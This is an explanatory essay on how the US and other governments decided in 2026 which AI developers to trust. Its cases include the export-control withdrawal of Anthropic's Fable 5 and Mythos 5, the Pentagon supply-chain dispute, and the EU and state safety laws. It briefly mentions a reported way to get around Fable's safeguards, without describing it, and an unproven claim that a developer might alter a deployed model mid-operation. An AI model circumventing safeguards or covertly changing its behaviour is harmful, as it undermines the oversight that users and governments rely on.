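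A funder's bargaining power usually shrinks as a developer grows. In 2017 a $30 million donor could get a seat on OpenAI's board. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, and the same sum would have bought about 0.004% of it. Small funders could bargain better by acting together or by agreeing terms with developers before they become valuable. Those terms would need to survive later investment rounds, when richer backers may ask the developer to remove them.

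## Governments deciding which developers to trust

A private funder can reject a founder over one bad impression and never explain why. A government has much less freedom to do this because it can demand documents, send inspectors and forbid sales, and the law limits how it uses those powers. In the United States, officials may not punish a company for its opinions, they generally owe it fair procedure before taking away its rights, and courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The public also suffers from a government's mistakes. Trusting a careless developer may lead to harm to people who never dealt with it, and blocking a careful one deprives its customers of a product and may leave them using something worse.

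A government that can require a developer to hand over its test results has less need to guess whether the chief executive is honest. When governments assess individuals, as they do for security clearances and senior bank jobs, they use written criteria. The United States had no such criteria for the heads of AI developers in 2026, when it began deciding which models companies could release and to whom.

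### The June 2026 order on early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

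This test concerns the model, so it leaves little room for officials' opinions of a chief executive. But the test is classified, so the public can't see it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model. The order also gave no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, whom officials and developers would pick together, so personal connections could easily influence the choice. A company that thought it had been unfairly excluded couldn't sue under the order, because it created no enforceable rights.

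Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without authority from an existing or new statute. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used an existing statute, the law on exports.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it had more safeguards. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the administration that people could get around those safeguards. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett (2026) describe tense calls on 12 June in which officials urged Dario Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it.

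That evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, so the company shut off both models for everybody.

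Nobody published a test that the models had failed. A White House official said the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had proof. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. Both accounts could be true, since the two sides disagreed mainly about how much the bypass mattered, which outsiders had no way to judge.

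Officials made their complaints about Amodei and his company much more public than their evidence about the model. Officials told Cai and Haslett that when they first tried to reach Amodei, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official accused Anthropic of knowing about the risk and releasing the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the solution might be an "attitude fix".

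If Anthropic had refused to repair a serious flaw, that would be good evidence about whether to trust it, while a slow reply or an irritating manner would be almost no evidence. The officials complained about both kinds of behavior at once, and without a written explanation it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and Fable returned on 1 July. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and work diligently with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. These promises are useful, but again nobody published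 a standard that the models now met.

Two months later, a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied, explaining that the company had done what the administration asked. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credits Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, with much of the work of repairing the relationship, and notes that Brown praised a post by Trump about data centres the same week. Doing what officials ask is some evidence that a company will cooperate with them again, but it is weak evidence of integrity, because a dishonest company also has strong reason to please the people who can switch off its products.

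### From voluntary review to licensing

At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration cleared a wider launch by 8 July.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's delay as the answer to whether officials had singled Anthropic out. The delay is evidence that they hadn't, at least not entirely. Suppose officials worried about security would hold back the next powerful model from a friendlier company 80% of the time, and officials retaliating against Anthropic would do so 40% of the time. The delay then doubles the odds that security was the motive. It doesn't explain why officials sent OpenAI a request but threatened Anthropic with prosecution,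 though part of the reason may be that Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July officials were deciding which organisations would get new models first, a choice that developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The administration finished its review framework in early August but didn't publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework, who said it covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempted American models that anyone can download. Its definition of covered models was loose enough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

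An unpublished, loosely worded rule gives officials the most freedom in borderline cases, which is where a friend in the White House would help a company most. There may still be good technical reasons for where the rule draws the line.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which the legal publication Lawfare ran in October. He lists what the secrecy leaves unclear, including which models are covered and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. Conner had argued this at greater length in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The export controls showed every developer what might happen if it declined a "voluntary" request, though no single step created a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation,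 a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

They seem correct. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, and whether developers can safely skip a review is a fair test of whether it is voluntary. Developers also got none of the published criteria, deadlines or rights of appeal that come with an ordinary licence.

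### The White House Accord

The administration's next step relied more on evidence from inside the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

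*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to in December.

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say which technical safeguards it will build and when |
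| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules for those safeguards and try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

The Accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise to appoint an auditor by signing a contract on December 31 for a narrow check of a single system. None of the five commitments includes publishing the auditor's findings. The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely.

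Still, all six companies made the same commitments under the Accord, ones that outsiders can verify. That makes it a fairer basis for trust than a cabinet secretary's opinion of a chief executive. It would be a much better one if the companies had also agreed on what the auditors must examine and who can read the results.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Personal hostility was more open in a dispute that had begun in January. Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic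 refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.

Officials attacked Amodei's character. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on social media that he was a liar with a God complex. Amodei said that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the department's terms, and that disagreeing with the government was patriotic.

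The department's legal grounds were different and rested on two procurement laws, one of them meant to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. The department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing so once the military was running the model. It also sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on how the military should use AI.

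Two courts reached different results under the two laws. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under the sabotage law. *Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Effort To ‘Punish’ Anthropic* (Gold and Cole, 2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that a company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. On 27 August she blocked the designation permanently, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it fair procedure. MeriTalk reports that she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

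On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, which dates from 2018. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national security risk covered by that law. So the department could keep Claude out of its systems, but it could not use the designation that Lin had blocked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was considering its options.

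The dispute illustrates why a government can distrust a supplier without judging it dishonest. Anthropic had stated a principle and kept to it even though it lost a major customer by doing so, which is integrity as the term is used here. The department could accept this and still reasonably refuse to depend on a company whose principles might conflict with the department's orders. Ending the contract would have dealt with that problem. Declaring the company a potential saboteur required evidence of sabotage, which calling its chief executive a liar did not provide.

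### Rules that require evidence from the developer

Other governments have passed laws that require the largest developers to produce documents, test results or incident reports, regardless of what anyone thinks of their chief executives.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Test models for serious risks and reduce them; report serious incidents; keep technical documents that regulators can demand | Duties began in August 2025, with until August 2027 for models already on sale; the Act's powers to fine developers started in August 2026 |
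| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European rules have the largest penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. Before fining a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

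Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, which broke no rule but meant it still had to show compliance in some other way. This arrangement separates voluntary steps from legal requirements much more clearly than the American framework does.

The state laws face some political risk. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2025) and calls for federal legislation to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). But a president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so developers have to obey these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

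None of these laws guarantees good evidence. Developers write their own safety frameworks and can make them vague, and a regulator with too few technical staff may not notice what a report leaves out. But a regulator can compare a company's report with other companies' reports and with later events, which nobody can do with an official's sense that a chief executive is on the right side.

### How much discretion officials need

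Some arguments for letting officials use their judgment are strong. Officials may need to act before anyone can hold a hearing. Jassy's warning about Fable reached the White House on a Thursday, and the controls followed on Friday. Officials may also have secret information, such as a working attack method that would help criminals if a court published it. Lawmakers can't list every danger in advance. The June order, for instance, covered hacking and would have been little use against a model that helped people make a biological weapon.

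Even the critics accept that the government needs some emergency power. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily.

The argument from speed supports a short halt much better than a long one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that would do $2 billion of damage, and withdrawing the model would prevent the attack. Each day without it costs users and the company $10 million. The expected damage is $100 million, so a halt of up to ten days is worthwhile. If investigators then find that the chance is only 1%, the expected damage falls to $20 million, which justifies two more days. Weak evidence can therefore justify an immediate halt, but only if officials keep checking the evidence. Lutnick's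 restrictions on Fable were to last "until further notice", and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Favouritism is the most obvious danger of discretion. Conner points out that under secret rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the secrecy might make it hard to find out. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on speech.

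Capture, in which companies steer the officials who are supposed to oversee them, is harder to see. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The largest companies know the most about the subject, but they could also write a scale that suits their own products. Companies can also report on each other. Amazon's warning about Fable was more credible than most such reports would be, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from the withdrawal. However, Amazon also makes competing models. A warning from a rival with nothing to lose should count for less until someone has confirmed it.

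Lin's ruling is the best evidence of retaliation because she reached it after reviewing the government's own records. Retaliation also harms the government, which relies on developers to report alarming test results. In April, Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and that announcement helped prompt the June order. If developers come to believe that revealing a danger brings punishment and that flattering officials brings relief, they will reveal less.

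PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, an adviser in the previous administration, as calling the new arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. Officials who have neither a test nor the staff to run one can rely on little except their impressions of the companies and their leaders.

### What a fair test would contain

A government could keep its emergency powers and still remove most of the room for personal relations to influence its decisions. It would start by publishing its criteria and applying them to every developer with comparably capable models. It could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would not need to hide the subjects it assesses, the thresholds it sets or the kinds of evidence it considers. Most of that evidence would come from the organisation, including test results, incident reports, outside evaluations and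 a record of which promises it has kept.

Officials could still consider a leader's character, but only as shown by documented conduct. If a chief executive had told regulators that a model passed a test it had failed, officials should be able to count this against the company. They should have to identify the statement, cite the evidence that it was false, and let the chief executive respond. Complaints that a leader is arrogant, slow to return calls or politically hostile wouldn't be grounds for distrust.

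Officials who restricted a model would give the company written reasons at the time, or within a few days in an emergency. If some reasons were secret, a judge with access to them could check that they existed and supported the decision. An emergency restriction would expire after perhaps two weeks unless officials justified renewing it. Officials would have to choose the narrowest measure that dealt with the risk, and the company could appeal to someone who had not made the original decision. A defence bill before Congress in July contained one such limit, which would stop the department from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

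The government would also review its decision whenever control of the developer changed. A British bank needs approval for each new chief executive, but a lighter review might be enough for an AI developer. Within a month or so, the new leader would confirm or withdraw the company's existing commitments in writing, and officials would check whether the people responsible for safety still had their jobs and powers. The same review would apply if a founder gained voting control or the board lost its power to dismiss the chief executive.

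Changes in government matter just as much. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed the officials running AI policy "for now", with Lutnick first. If Lutnick and Brown both left, their trust in each other would be lost, and a successor might know only that the two had got on well. Officials should therefore keep a file of the evidence behind each decision and a log of their private contacts with the company. A new secretary could still reverse a decision, but would have to point to new evidence or a mistake in the old reasoning.
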